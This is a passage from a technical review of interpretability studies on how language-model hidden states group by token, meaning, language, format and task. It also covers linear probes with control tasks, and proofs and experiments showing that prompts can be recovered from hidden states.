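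The labeling instructions make the zero for output less decisive. The labeling model was told to choose "input" if the current token and its context best explained a cluster. This also covers grouping by meaning or by task, so the 93% and 96% aren't shares of clusters that group by tokens. The model was also told to treat the predicted tokens as auxiliary evidence, and to choose "both" only if the input and the predicted tokens each independently supported the interpretation. These rules favor "input" whenever the two kinds of evidence agree, as they often do.

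HDBSCAN assigned about 65% of tokens to clusters in early layers but only about 40% in later ones, so the labels for late layers describe a minority of the tokens. The other tokens' states may vary more gradually, or they may group in ways that the clustering settings missed.

Clusters of longer passages can be even harder to interpret. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) clusters sentences from the written reasoning of gpt-oss-20b by their layer-15 states, averaged over each sentence. K-means with 12 clusters agreed only weakly with labels for each sentence's function in the reasoning (normalized mutual information of 0.131), and HDBSCAN left out 77.1% of the sentences as noise. A sentence's function is probably the nearest equivalent of a task in this kind of text, and it explains little of the clustering. Averaging may be part of the reason, because it favors grouping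 by tokens.

### Nearest neighbors that share a next word

Some of the earliest evidence that nearby states share outputs comes from a method for improving predictions. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, saved the hidden state and the next word for each of 103 million positions in a model's training text. For a new context, they found the 1,024 nearest saved states, made a prediction from the words that followed them, giving closer states more weight, and blended it with the model's own prediction. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 18.65 to 16.12 without further training. Repeated phrases explain little of this, since adding a model based on counts of short word sequences improved perplexity by only about 0.2. The inputs to the last layer's MLP worked best for finding neighbors, better than the final output. But the size of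 the gain doesn't measure how strongly states group by next word. Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, recovered about 55% of the gain in a similar model without using neighbors. They trained a second unembedding matrix on states from the last layer's attention and blended the two predictions.

### Where the depth profiles agree and disagree

| Evidence | Token position | Early layers | Later layers |
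|---|---|---|---|
| Grid puzzles | Closing bracket after the examples | Layout | Action |
| MMLU, five examples | Last token | Subject | Letter in Llama3-70B, barely in the smaller models |
| MMLU, fine-tuned | Last token | Subject, weakly | Letter |
| Wikipedia text | Any token | Grammar and word form, with separate clusters for meaning | More mixing of grammar and meaning, some evidence of output |

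In every case, the grouping in early layers could come from properties that are visible in the input, and properties the model has to infer become more prominent in later layers. The small transformer that Wu and Varshney trained on invented instructions also grouped prompts by task more strongly in higher layers.

In two studies of 32-layer models, the largest change from fine-tuning began near the middle of the network, although the studies used different text, training and clustering methods. Doimo and colleagues measured how many of a state's nearest neighbors stayed the same after fine-tuning. In Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, the overlap fell from 0.5 to about 0.3 between layers 13 and 17. Specht and colleagues compared the clusters of Llama-3.1-8B with those of Tulu 3, a series of models trained further from it. Agreement dropped between layers 14 and 15 and stayed lower until about layer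 22.

Grouping by abstract properties is clearest at different depths. Grouping by MMLU subject peaks at layers 4 to 7 with five examples, but grouping by action in grid puzzles peaks much later. The early subject peak may be due to shared examples. It may also occur because a few technical words are enough to identify a subject, whereas identifying an action requires comparing whole grids. Grouping by action also peaks at different depths in closely related models, in the middle layers of Qwen3.5-27B but near the end of Qwen3.5-9B.

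The studies disagree more about the middle layers, where states group by action in grid puzzles but largely by grammar and word form in Wikipedia text. The choice of token position probably explains much of this difference. Mondorf and colleagues always read the state at a closing bracket, so their states could not group by current token. Specht and colleagues sampled positions throughout each sentence, where the current word varies and strongly influences the state. A model's states could therefore group by current token across a whole text and by action among states at the same token.

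In the last layers, how strongly states group by output seems to depend on whether the model is about to answer. A fine-tuned model at the end of an MMLU prompt has four possible outputs, and its states group by them. In the middle of a Wikipedia sentence, thousands of next tokens are plausible, and few clusters show evidence of grouping by output. Abrahao's measurements on Wikipedia fit this pattern, since the token that actually came next explained only a small part of the variance near the final layer in most models. In the grid puzzles, the model isn't about to answer, and the states still group more by action than by the other three labels, none of which describes the predicted next token.

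## The same content in different languages, wordings and formats

A translation keeps a sentence's meaning but replaces most of its tokens, so translations can test whether a model groups inputs by meaning or by surface form. Studies of translations find that sentences with the same meaning have similar hidden states in the middle layers. But a study of logic problems written in 15 formats finds that hidden states group by format at every depth it sampled. The studies compared different pairs of prompts, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

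### Phrases made of the same words

In *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers* (2020), Lang Yu and Allyson Ettinger tested whether BERT, XLNet and other early transformers represent the meaning of a two-word phrase or just its words. They compared the similarity of phrase vectors with human judgments of how similar the phrases were. The match was much weaker once they controlled for word overlap, for example by using pairs with the same two words in reverse order. They concluded that the vectors relied heavily on word content, and found little evidence that the models combined the words into a phrase meaning.

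A similar control produced a different result in newer models. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared English sentences with logical formulas that record who did what. The formula for "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" labels Eleanor as the seller and Evelyn as the recipient. Swapping the two names makes the formula wrong but leaves the word overlap unchanged. Across 2,233 such sentences, a model's internal state for the sentence was closer to its state for the correct formula than to its state for the swapped one. This was still true when the researchers also shuffled the parts of the formula. The effect was barely present in BLOOM, the oldest and arguably weakest model they tested, so they suggested that such representations come with greater capability.

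### Translations, sums and captions

The paper takes its name from a theory in neuroscience, according to which one brain region stores meaning and connects the regions for sight, hearing and other senses. Wu and colleagues propose that language models have a similar arrangement. Early layers convert each kind of input into a shared space, where inputs with the same meaning lie close together, and the last layers convert the result into the required language or format. For translations, this predicts

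cos(English sentence, its Chinese translation) > cos(English sentence, another Chinese sentence)

One study put 5,260 professionally translated sentence pairs into a template and compared the hidden states at the last token in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Llama-2 and Llama-3 are trained mostly on English, Baichuan-2 mostly on Chinese, and BLOOM on a more balanced mix of languages. In all four, the states for translations were more similar than those for unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers.

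The same test succeeded for 1,000 images and their captions in LLaVA-7B and Chameleon-7B, which process both images and text. An image shares no words with its caption, and neither model's training explicitly rewards similar states for the two, so the similarity emerged from learning to predict tokens.

The evidence from arithmetic is weaker. "5+3" and "five plus three" had similar states, but the embeddings of digits and number words are already close. "5+3" was also closer to "two plus six" than to expressions with a different value. However, expressions with the same value tend to contain numbers of similar size, while many of the others contain much larger or smaller numbers because the first number could have two digits. A stricter baseline would use expressions that differ in value by one.

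Exact English equivalents of unfinished programs are hard to obtain, so for code the researchers used the logit lens. At 6,923 commas inside Python lists, Llama-2's middle layers scored the English word "and" higher than the token that actually came next, while the final layers scored the actual token higher. At 540 positions where a function argument was due, the early and middle layers scored the argument's name, such as "start", higher than the expression required there.

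The lens shows the same pattern for Chinese text. When Llama-3 read 1,000 Chinese passages from Wikipedia, its states from about layer 17 to layer 31 were closer to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) had already reported this pattern in the middle layers. Baichuan-2 showed the reverse, with states for English text closer to Chinese tokens, and BLOOM had no clear dominant language. BLOOM's states for translations of the same text were still close together, so a shared space doesn't have to resemble any one language.

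These lens results concern the predicted continuation, so they may not show grouping by meaning. A sentence and its translation have the same meaning, but they also have the same next word, apart from its language. Their states could be close because both encode the same next concept, such as "write". That would be grouping by output, with outputs defined by concept instead of by token. The translation test can't show whether the states are close because of shared meaning or shared output.

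The return of language-specific states in the last layers is less surprising, since prompts that continue in different languages need different final states.

### Moving a concept between languages

If the shared component of the states affects the output, a change computed from English prompts should also work in other languages. Wu and colleagues subtracted Llama-3's middle-layer state for "Bad" from its state for "Good" and added the difference while the model continued 1,000 Spanish and 1,000 Chinese texts. This steered the sentiment about as well as a difference computed from Spanish or Chinese words, usually with little loss of fluency or relevance.

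The researchers used states from sums written in English words to steer the model toward 2 instead of 3 in sums such as "4=1+3". The model usually adjusted the rest of its output to keep the sum correct, as in "4=1+2+1", rather than just repeating the inserted number. With the strongest steering, this happened in over 90% of 846 sums. For code, adding the difference between the vectors for "start" and "end" turned up to 67% of 159 calls of the form "range(end)" into "range(0, end)". In Chameleon, replacing the states for a patch of color with the unembedding vector of another color word could change the color that the model reported.

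Steering only requires the direction from "bad" to "good" to be similar in each language, so the Spanish and English states can still be far apart.

In *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024), Dumas, Wendler and colleagues used activation patching to find where a model encodes a concept and where it encodes the language of the answer. One prompt asked the model to translate a word from German to Italian, and another asked it to translate a different word from French to Chinese. The researchers inserted the last-token state from the first prompt into a run on the second, one layer at a time. They used 200 pairs of prompts with about 40 concepts on each side.

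If the patched state specifies only the language, the model should translate the second prompt's word into Italian. If it also specifies the concept, the model should translate the first prompt's word instead. Dumas and colleagues found that the output language is encoded in an earlier layer than the concept. The output language is part of the task, so at the last token the models determined part of the task before the answer.

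They also averaged a concept's states over several languages and patched in the average, and the models translated the concept better than before. Averaging weakens whatever is specific to one language, so this is strong evidence that the models can use a representation of the concept that doesn't depend on its source language. Like the steering results, it doesn't show that the shared component accounts for most of the distance between states.

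### Topic against language

None of these experiments asks whether meaning outweighs language. In the translation test, both comparison sentences are in Chinese, so language can't favor either of them. To see what this leaves out, the state for content p in surface form f can be divided into four parts:

x(p, f) = m + a(f) + b(p) + e(p, f)

Here m is the mean over all prompts, a(f) is the part shared by prompts in the same form, b(p) is the part shared by versions of the same content, and e(p, f) is the remainder. The translation test can succeed whenever b(p) differs between sentences, no matter how much a(f) differs between languages. States group by meaning more than by language only if b(p) varies more than a(f).

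Ng (2026) compared the two directly in *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, then enlarged the experiment in a follow-up post, *Do LLMs Break the Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis?* The larger version has eight sentences on different topics, such as photosynthesis, soup and contracts, each in eight languages, for a total of 64 sentences and 2,016 pairs. The table shows the reported averages for Qwen3.5-27B.

| Pair | Number of pairs | Mean cosine similarity |
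|---|---|---|
| Same content, different language | 224 | 0.902 |
| Same language, different content | 224 | 0.891 |
| Both different | 1,568 | 0.829 |

On average, pairs that share content are 0.073 more similar than unrelated pairs, and pairs that share a language are 0.062 more similar, so content has only a slight advantage. The post labels the figures as centered, but they look like raw similarities. As with centered class means, 64 centered states of similar length should have an average cosine of −1/63, or about −0.02, but the average over all the pairs in the table is 0.84.

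The layer-by-layer curves are clearer. In layers 0 to 5, the similarities vary sharply and language is prominent. From about layer 10 to layer 45, a sentence is closer to its translations than to other sentences in its own language. After that, language becomes prominent again. Ng found the same three phases in MiniMax M2.5, GLM-4.7 and GPT-OSS-120B, which have quite different architectures.

Shared tokens can't explain the middle phase, because most of the language pairs don't use the same script, although French and English have some word roots in common, as do Chinese and Japanese. The number of sentences is a more serious limitation. Each topic consists of one sentence and its translations, so the experiment can't distinguish grouping by topic from grouping by exact meaning. The eight sentences also differ greatly in content. Grouping by meaning would be harder with eight sentences about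 photosynthesis, because b(p) would vary less.

### One circuit in fifteen formats

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier for LLM Intelligence*, found strong grouping by surface form. They generated logic circuits with 5 or 6 inputs and 12 to 16 gates and asked how many outputs would change if one input flipped. Each problem appeared in 15 formats, including ordinary English, Boolean expressions, a matrix and several circuit notations.

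Qwen3-32B solved every problem written as Boolean expressions but only 12.5% of those written as a "signal propagation trace". To investigate the gap, the researchers averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of each prompt and measured how well the averages separated by format:

| Layer | Silhouette by format | Share of variance between formats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (embeddings) | 0.944 | 97.8% |
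| 32 | 0.943 | 95.0% |
| 64 (last) | 0.931 | 96.8% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the model represents each format in its own subspace and never merges these subspaces. They call this separation direct evidence that the way a problem is written limits how well a model can solve it.

The first row of the table undermines much of this interpretation. At layer 0, the model has not computed anything yet, so the average contains only token embeddings. It still separates the formats almost perfectly because they use different tokens. Averages at later layers still include these embeddings, and the scores at layers 32 and 64 are close to what the input alone produces.

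The prompts also make the format unusually easy to detect. The printed examples begin by naming their format, and attention can carry that information to every later token. Prompt length also varies with the format, from about 250 tokens for Boolean expressions to almost 2,000 for the matrix.

By contrast, the contents are very similar. Every prompt contains a small circuit of the same kind and asks the same type of question, and the problems differ mainly in their gates and connections. This is nearly the opposite of Ng's experiment, where the contents ranged from soup to contract law. Because the formats differ much more than the problems do, the comparison will tend to show grouping by format. It also can't test grouping by task, because all the prompts involve the same task.

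Some of the formats don't contain the same information. The printed example of the signal propagation trace lists the values entering each gate but not the signals they come from. A reader can't generally work out what would happen if an input changed, which may explain the low accuracy. The compact gate notation uses the letter N for NOT, NAND and NOR. The states for these two formats should differ from the others partly because the prompts differ in content.

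Separation by format can't explain the differences in accuracy. The model solves over 92% of the problems written as netlists, Lisp trees or layered execution plans, even though each of these formats also forms a separate cluster. The model can evidently solve the same problem in different formats without its states for them being close together.

### What the remaining 3% could contain

Yang and colleagues attribute the remaining 3.2% of the variance at layer 64 to differences in logical content. Even if that is right, a small share of the variance can be enough to encode the content reliably. Suppose the total variance is 100, with 96.8 from a(f), 3.2 from b(p) and nothing from the remainder. The average squared distances are then roughly:

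| Pair | Squared distance |
|---|---|
| Same format, different problem | 6 |
| Same problem, different format | 194 |
| Both different | 200 |

These states group overwhelmingly by format, but they would also pass a version of the translation test, since 194 is less than 200. Subtracting each format's mean state would leave only b(p), so all 15 versions of a problem would coincide. A probe trained on some formats could identify the same problem in the others.

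If the remaining variance instead came entirely from e(p, f), removing the format means would reveal no shared content, and a probe trained on one format would fail on the others. The published scores fit both possibilities, so we can't tell from them whether Qwen3-32B has a format-independent representation of the circuit.

Some evidence suggests that models encode content in a small part of the space. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* examined 11 models on six scientific topics. The topics occupied low-dimensional subspaces that a linear boundary could separate, more clearly in deeper layers. Such subspaces could easily account for little of the total variance. Topics are much easier to tell apart than the wiring of two circuits, though, so this finding makes the first possibility plausible but does not establish it.

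### Position and movement

*The Geometry of Reasoning* (2025) proposes another way in which surface form and content could both shape the states. It treats a chain of reasoning as a path, with one point y for each step, and studies the movement between points:

Δy(t) = y(t) − y(t − 1)

If a language adds the same vector to every point, that vector cancels when one point is subtracted from the next. Two arguments with the same logic could then lie in different regions but move in the same directions. Suppose an English argument passes through (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and its Chinese version passes through (10, 5), (11, 5) and (11, 6). Both move by (1, 0) and then (0, 1), even though their positions group by language.

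The paper's hypothesis allows a change of topic or language to rotate a path as well as shift it. The Chinese path might instead pass through (10, 5), (10, 6) and (9, 6). Each step would then be at right angles to the corresponding English step, but both paths would still turn left by 90 degrees. The paper therefore predicts that arguments with the same logical skeleton will have highly correlated curvature, which measures how sharply a path bends.

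A match in curvature would be evidence that the states track the logical structure of an argument without being grouped by it. But arguments with the same structure may also have similar sentence lengths, connecting words and numbers of clauses, and any of these could bend the paths in similar places. A useful control would compare arguments with the same layout and connecting words but different logic.

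### Features that follow form

The divide between form and content also appears when researchers break a hidden state into smaller parts. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to express each hidden state as a combination of a limited number of learned directions, called features. *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, a forum post, used these features to compare 688 short texts in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 9B. Most of the texts came in sets of three that expressed one idea in different forms, such as mathematical symbols, words and prose.

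The post first looked at "specialist" features, which respond much more strongly to one kind of text than to others. Two versions of the same topic in different forms shared few specialists. The average overlap (shared specialists divided by all specialists in either form) was 0.15 in GPT-2 Small and 0.18 in Gemma, and about a third of the pairs shared none. Some of this low overlap is expected, because choosing features for their selectivity favors narrow ones.

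When the post compared texts using all their features, topic mattered more than form. In GPT-2 Small, texts on the same topic in different forms had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, compared with 0.14 for texts on different topics. In Gemma, the same-topic average was 0.13 higher, although the post's summary table gives the two averages as 0.83 and 0.70 and its main text gives them as 0.93 and 0.80. Silhouette scores were also higher for topic than for form, but only by 0.04 in GPT-2 Small and 0.08 in Gemma.

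The two results are compatible because a similarity score adds up contributions from every active feature. A few features can mark a text as symbolic or verbal while many weaker ones reflect its subject. In Gemma, the symbolic and verbal forms shared about 60% of their 20 most active features, even though they did not share most of the specialist features.

The labels make it hard to draw a stronger conclusion. The "topics" include Python, formal writing and non-English text, which are largely matters of surface form. The forms of non-English text are Spanish, French and German, and these texts aren't exact translations of one another. A fair comparison would pair each topic with each form, but no mathematical text has "French" as its form. Some of the grouping by topic may therefore be grouping by vocabulary or notation.

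The layers where inputs were grouped by topic don't match the translation results either. This grouping appeared at every layer tested in GPT-2 Small, but only at the last layer tested in Gemma. It was absent at earlier Gemma layers such as 23 and 30 of 42, where we would expect grouping by meaning based on the translation studies.

### Can layer, pooling and centering explain the disagreement?

A difference in layer alone can't explain why the translation and circuit results differ. At layer 32 of Qwen3-32B, in the middle of the network, the circuit prompts separated by format about as strongly as they did in the embeddings. But Ng's sentences grouped by meaning in the middle of a related model.

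Pooling (averaging over tokens or using just one) could explain more. The circuit study averaged over entire prompts, which favors grouping by tokens, while Wu and colleagues used the last token. The prompts printed in the circuit study end with the same question and instructions, so their last-token states all start from the same embedding. Comparing those states would have been fairer, especially if the prompts hadn't begun with the format name.

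The effect of centering depends on which mean is subtracted. Subtracting the mean of all the prompts, as in Ng's curves, can change cosine similarities but not the share of variance between formats. Subtracting a separate mean for each language or format removes a(f), so the inputs can no longer group by average differences in form. This can reveal content that the versions share, but it cannot show whether that shared component is larger than the effect of form.

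The choice of prompts may matter as much as any of these. The eight sentences differ far more in meaning than the circuits do, and the circuit formats differ in vocabulary, length and sometimes the information they contain. "Meaning" outweighs "form" in only one of the two sets of prompts, so neither result shows which matters more in general.

These studies leave several comparisons open:

- **Similar meanings in different languages.** The sentences should include some that differ by a single fact, with several sentences per topic. This would separate exact meaning from topic and make the contest with language harder.
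- **Formats with the same information.** Researchers could remove the format names, check that a person can solve each version, and measure the last-token states at every layer. They could then subtract the format means and check whether each state's nearest neighbor in another format is the same problem.
- **Rewordings within one language.** Translations change nearly every token, but users more often rephrase a request with some of the same words. A convincing test would compare a paraphrase that has few words in common with the original to a near copy that has a different meaning. The swapped names in the formulas come close, but they involve a special notation.
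- **The same meaning with different outputs.** A sentence and its translation usually call for equivalent continuations. Following each sentence with one of two instructions, such as giving its topic or counting its verbs, would show whether states stay close when the meaning of the sentence is the same but the required answer isn't.
- **Use across formats.** Dumas and colleagues moved concepts between languages. The equivalent for circuits would be to patch a state from a Boolean expression into a run on a netlist of a different circuit and see whether the answer follows the patched circuit.

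## What probes and inversion recover from a single state

In the logic-circuit study, the states grouped overwhelmingly by format, but a few percent of the variance could still have been enough to identify the circuit. Researchers can look for information like this by using a probe to read one chosen property, such as the task, from a hidden state, or by using inversion to try to recover the prompt itself.

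### How a probe works

To build a probe, researchers run a model on labeled prompts, record the hidden state h at one layer and position, and train a classifier to predict the label from h. They leave the language model unchanged. A linear probe computes

p(label | h) = softmax(A h + b)

where A has one row of weights per label, b has one constant per label, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The researchers then measure accuracy on held-out prompts.

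A probe's weights are learned, so it can ignore the directions that account for most of the distance between states. Suppose the first coordinate of every state is 10 or −10, depending on the wording, and the second is 0.1 or −0.1, depending on the task. The states group by wording, and the task accounts for only 0.01% of the variance. But a probe that checks the sign of the second coordinate identifies the task every time. *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?* (2026) recommends measuring both how well a linear probe works and how far apart the groups lie, since the two can diverge.

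A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the property. The next section includes a case where task identity is readable but has no effect. A failed probe shows only that this type of classifier did not find the property with the training data it had.

### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed by memorizing. If "dog" is nearly always a noun, a probe that recognizes the word "dog" can label it correctly without any information about grammar in the state. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, the same one wherever the word appears, and trained a second probe to predict these tags. It can succeed only by recognizing words and memorizing their tags. The difference between the two accuracies is the selectivity:

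selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on control labels

The probed model is ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard. It has two recurrent layers on top of its word vectors. The table gives percentages. The "untrained" row uses ELMo's word vectors with a recurrent layer that has random weights.

| States | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
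| Layer 1 | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Layer 1 | MLP | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Layer 2 | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The four results are almost the same on real tags. But the MLP probe, which has a hidden layer, learned the random tags nearly as well as the real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Reducing that hidden layer from 1,000 dimensions to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Layer 1 has slightly higher accuracy than layer 2 but clearly lower selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe could more easily identify the word from layer 1.

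Control tasks remain a standard check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, presents them as the baseline for probes. But *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word a fixed tag removes the ambiguity of real language and can make the control task relatively trivial. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags fell substantially when the probe was applied to a model with random weights, so control accuracy depends on the states as well as on the probe.

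That dependence is useful for studying grouping, because accuracy on random tags partly measures how easily a probe can read the current token. In ELMo, this accuracy fell from 71.2% to 65.2% between layers.

For whole prompts, the equivalent control gives each template a random task label. If a probe learns these labels as well as the real ones, it may only be recognizing templates. Testing on new templates is a stricter check, since a probe can't predict random labels for templates it hasn't seen.

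### The current token and the next token

In an early study of transformers, *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) measured how information about the current and next tokens changes with depth. They trained six-layer models with a hidden size of 512 and collected states for 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens. At each layer, they sorted the states into 10,000 clusters with k-means, then estimated the mutual information between a state's cluster and each of the two tokens.

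In the left-to-right language model, information about the current token fell with depth while information about the next token rose. For each of 100 words, the researchers also mixed 1,000 of its occurrences with 9,000 occurrences of similar words and measured what share of a state's nearest neighbors were the same word. That share fell with depth, which fits the loss of information about the current token. A plot shows the states for "is", "are", "was" and "were" mixing in later layers.

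By contrast, a masked language model, which fills in hidden or altered words, partly lost the identity of the current token and then recovered it in the top layers. It predicts the token at the current position, so both models ended up with more information about what they had to predict.

The decline is less regular in newer models. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to identify the current token from states in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers, fell to a low around the middle layers, partly recovered and then fell again near the end. The difference from the 2019 result could come from the models or from the measure, since a linear probe can use small differences that k-means ignores.

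Rizwan and colleagues also compared distances between sentences. They took an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares many words with the original but differs in meaning. A set of three passes the test if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. Failures were most common in the middle layers, where the current token was hardest to read. Sentences that share words can therefore have similar states even where a probe has trouble identifying the individual tokens.

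However, the distances may partly reflect task. In CounterFact, one of the two datasets, the distractor usually changes only the entity in a factual statement, so it still calls for the same kind of fact. Grouping by task would therefore also place it close to the original. This could help explain why last-token states failed more often than averaged ones on CounterFact, even though averaging should favor shared words.

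### Genre and task category

Probes can also recover properties of whole passages. In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) predicted a text's genre from Mistral-7B's states, averaged over a passage. One dataset contained passages written by an instruction-tuned version of Mistral in five categories (instructions, explanation, speech, narrative and code). The other, CORE, contains web texts, which the researchers sorted into eight categories, including news reports, opinion and personal blogs.

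The best probes reached a macro F1 score (the average of the F1 scores for each category) of 0.98 on the generated passages and 0.71 on CORE. Scores were higher in deeper layers. The same probes did worse on a copy of Mistral with random weights, so training had made genre easier for probes to detect.

Comparing against a model with random weights doesn't rule out vocabulary as the explanation, since code and speech contain different words. The random model's embeddings are also random, so they lack the similarities between related words that a baseline of averaged static word vectors would include.

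In a two-dimensional plot of the CORE texts, the genres overlap so much that they are hard to tell apart, although a probe separates them moderately well. The plot comes from a small text-embedding model rather than Mistral, so it can't show how Mistral's states are arranged.

*Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, an abstract by Bouwens from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, covers types of task. Bouwens trained 128 linear probes across the layers of four instruction-tuned models, using 215 prompts in 16 categories. Some categories, such as spatial navigation and logical reasoning, became readable in earlier layers than others.

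With about 13 prompts per category, the data can support only a broad division into early, middle and late layers, and Bouwens claims no more than that. The finer ordering of categories depended heavily on preprocessing. The ordering from standardized states had a rank correlation of only 0.287 with the ordering from raw states and 0.101 with the ordering from states scaled to length 1. Some categories may also be readable in early layers because their prompts share words. Prompts about navigation, for example, probably share words like "north" and "left".

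### Information at the input and at the output

Token position matters as much for probes as for distances. In *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1, OLMO-2 and Qwen-2.5 models to make five kinds of yes-or-no judgment, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or a scenario is plausible. They placed the instruction before or after the text, or replaced it with four solved examples. They then used linear probes to predict the correct judgment from states averaged over either the text being judged or the model's output.

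| Measure | Text under evaluation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Largest spread in probe accuracy across prompt types | ±0.7 points | ±2.2 points |
| Correlation of probe accuracy with the model's accuracy (Kendall's τ) | −0.15 | 0.62 |
| Change in probe accuracy when later tokens can't attend to the instruction | −0.8 points | −3.0 points |

Probes could read the judgment from the text's states about equally well whether the instruction came before or after it. When the text comes first, its states can't depend on the instruction, because information only moves from earlier tokens to later ones. The models evidently encode some properties of a sentence, such as whether it is grammatical, before receiving an instruction about them. These results show that the states carry information about the right answer, but the probes were not used to test whether the states identify the task.

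Waldis and colleagues conclude that instructions mainly affect how a model turns information it has already encoded into output. Their interventions support this. Accuracy fell by only 4 points when they blocked the text from attending to the instruction, but by 58 points when they blocked all later tokens from attending to it. A 58-point drop would leave accuracy at roughly 8%, far below the 50% expected from guessing "yes" or "no", so most of the drop must come from models no longer answering in the required form rather than from wrong judgments.

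The correlation at the output also needs caution, because a probe can read "yes" or "no" from the answer word's embedding if the averaged output states include that word's position. Consistent with this explanation, the probes' predictions agreed with the models' answers most often in early layers, where the embedding makes up most of the state. Probing the last prompt token, before the model generates the answer, would avoid the problem.

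### Why different prompts almost never share a state

If information about the input fades with depth, two prompts might eventually end up with exactly the same state. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that this almost never happens. A map is injective if different inputs always have different outputs. Write r(s) for the final-layer state at the last token of prompt s. The theorem says that, with probability one,

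s ≠ s′ ⇒ r(s) ≠ r(s′)

for all prompts up to a fixed maximum length. It applies to decoder-only transformers, the type described so far, under these assumptions:

- The components are real-analytic functions, which are smooth and equal to a power series around every point. Common activation functions such as GELU qualify.
- The initial weights come from a continuous random distribution, such as a Gaussian.
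- Training consists of a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The proof starts with two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve in a plane has no area. It isn't zero everywhere, because some weights separate the prompts. For instance, an attention head could copy the first differing token to the last position. Random initial weights therefore have probability zero of giving the two prompts the same state. The number of possible prompts is finite, so the same holds for all pairs at once.

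A gradient step can stretch or bend the space of weights, but it can't flatten a region of that space, except on a set with zero volume. Training therefore has probability zero of reaching weights that give two different prompts the same internal state.

Exceptions are easy to build by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding, so that replacing one with the other leaves every state unchanged. The theorem also treats weights as real numbers, but computers store them with limited precision. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the argument to every layer and notes that it doesn't cover low-precision updates or gradient clipping, both common in practice.

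Nikolaou and colleagues therefore also searched for collisions in trained models. They compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and counted two states as identical if they were less than 0.000001 apart. They found no collisions. The closest pairs were this far apart:

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
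| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

They then took the ten prompts with the closest states and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. In Gemma3-1B this produced over 343 billion pairs, and again none collided.

In Llama 3 and Qwen models, von Strauss found that the smallest distances grow with depth because the state vectors get longer. Once rescaled, the distances stay roughly stable, so the growth doesn't mean that later layers separate prompts better. He saw no collisions at full precision or when he rounded the states to 8 bits, but a few appeared at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers.

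*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the theorem to output distributions, which implies that two prompts almost never give exactly the same predictions either. The final-layer algebra requires exactly equal predictions, so under this extension it almost never applies.

### Recovering the prompt

The theorem implies that someone with unlimited computing power could identify the whole prompt from its last-token state by trying every possible prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues give a practical algorithm, SIPIT, but it needs the states at every position in one layer.

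SIPIT works from left to right. For "The opposite of hot is", it tries candidate tokens at the first position until "The" reproduces the recorded state. It then tries tokens after "The" until one reproduces the second state, and so on. With T positions and a vocabulary of V tokens, it needs at most T × V attempts. SIPIT uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first, and it searched less than 0.22% of the vocabulary on average in compressed versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in about 28 seconds each.

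Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested a different search on GPT-2 Small, also using last-layer states at all positions. At each position, their method starts with an arbitrary embedding and adjusts it by gradient descent until the model's state approaches the recorded one. It then looks for a real token among those nearest to the adjusted embedding.

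It recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts from web pages exactly, using 2,000 candidate tokens per position and 1,000 gradient steps. With 10,000 candidates and 2,000 steps, it recovered 97.5%. The paper attributes the gain to the larger number of candidates, but doubling the steps alone raised recovery to 84%. SIPIT was 27 to 47 times faster on the same kind of prompt and made no errors.

The mistakes mostly involved common function words, which are hard to tell apart because they have many near neighbors among the embeddings. The method recovered content words almost perfectly. Wrong tokens were still easy to detect, because by the end of a prompt the accumulated mismatch with the recorded states was about ten orders of magnitude larger after an error than in a correct recovery.

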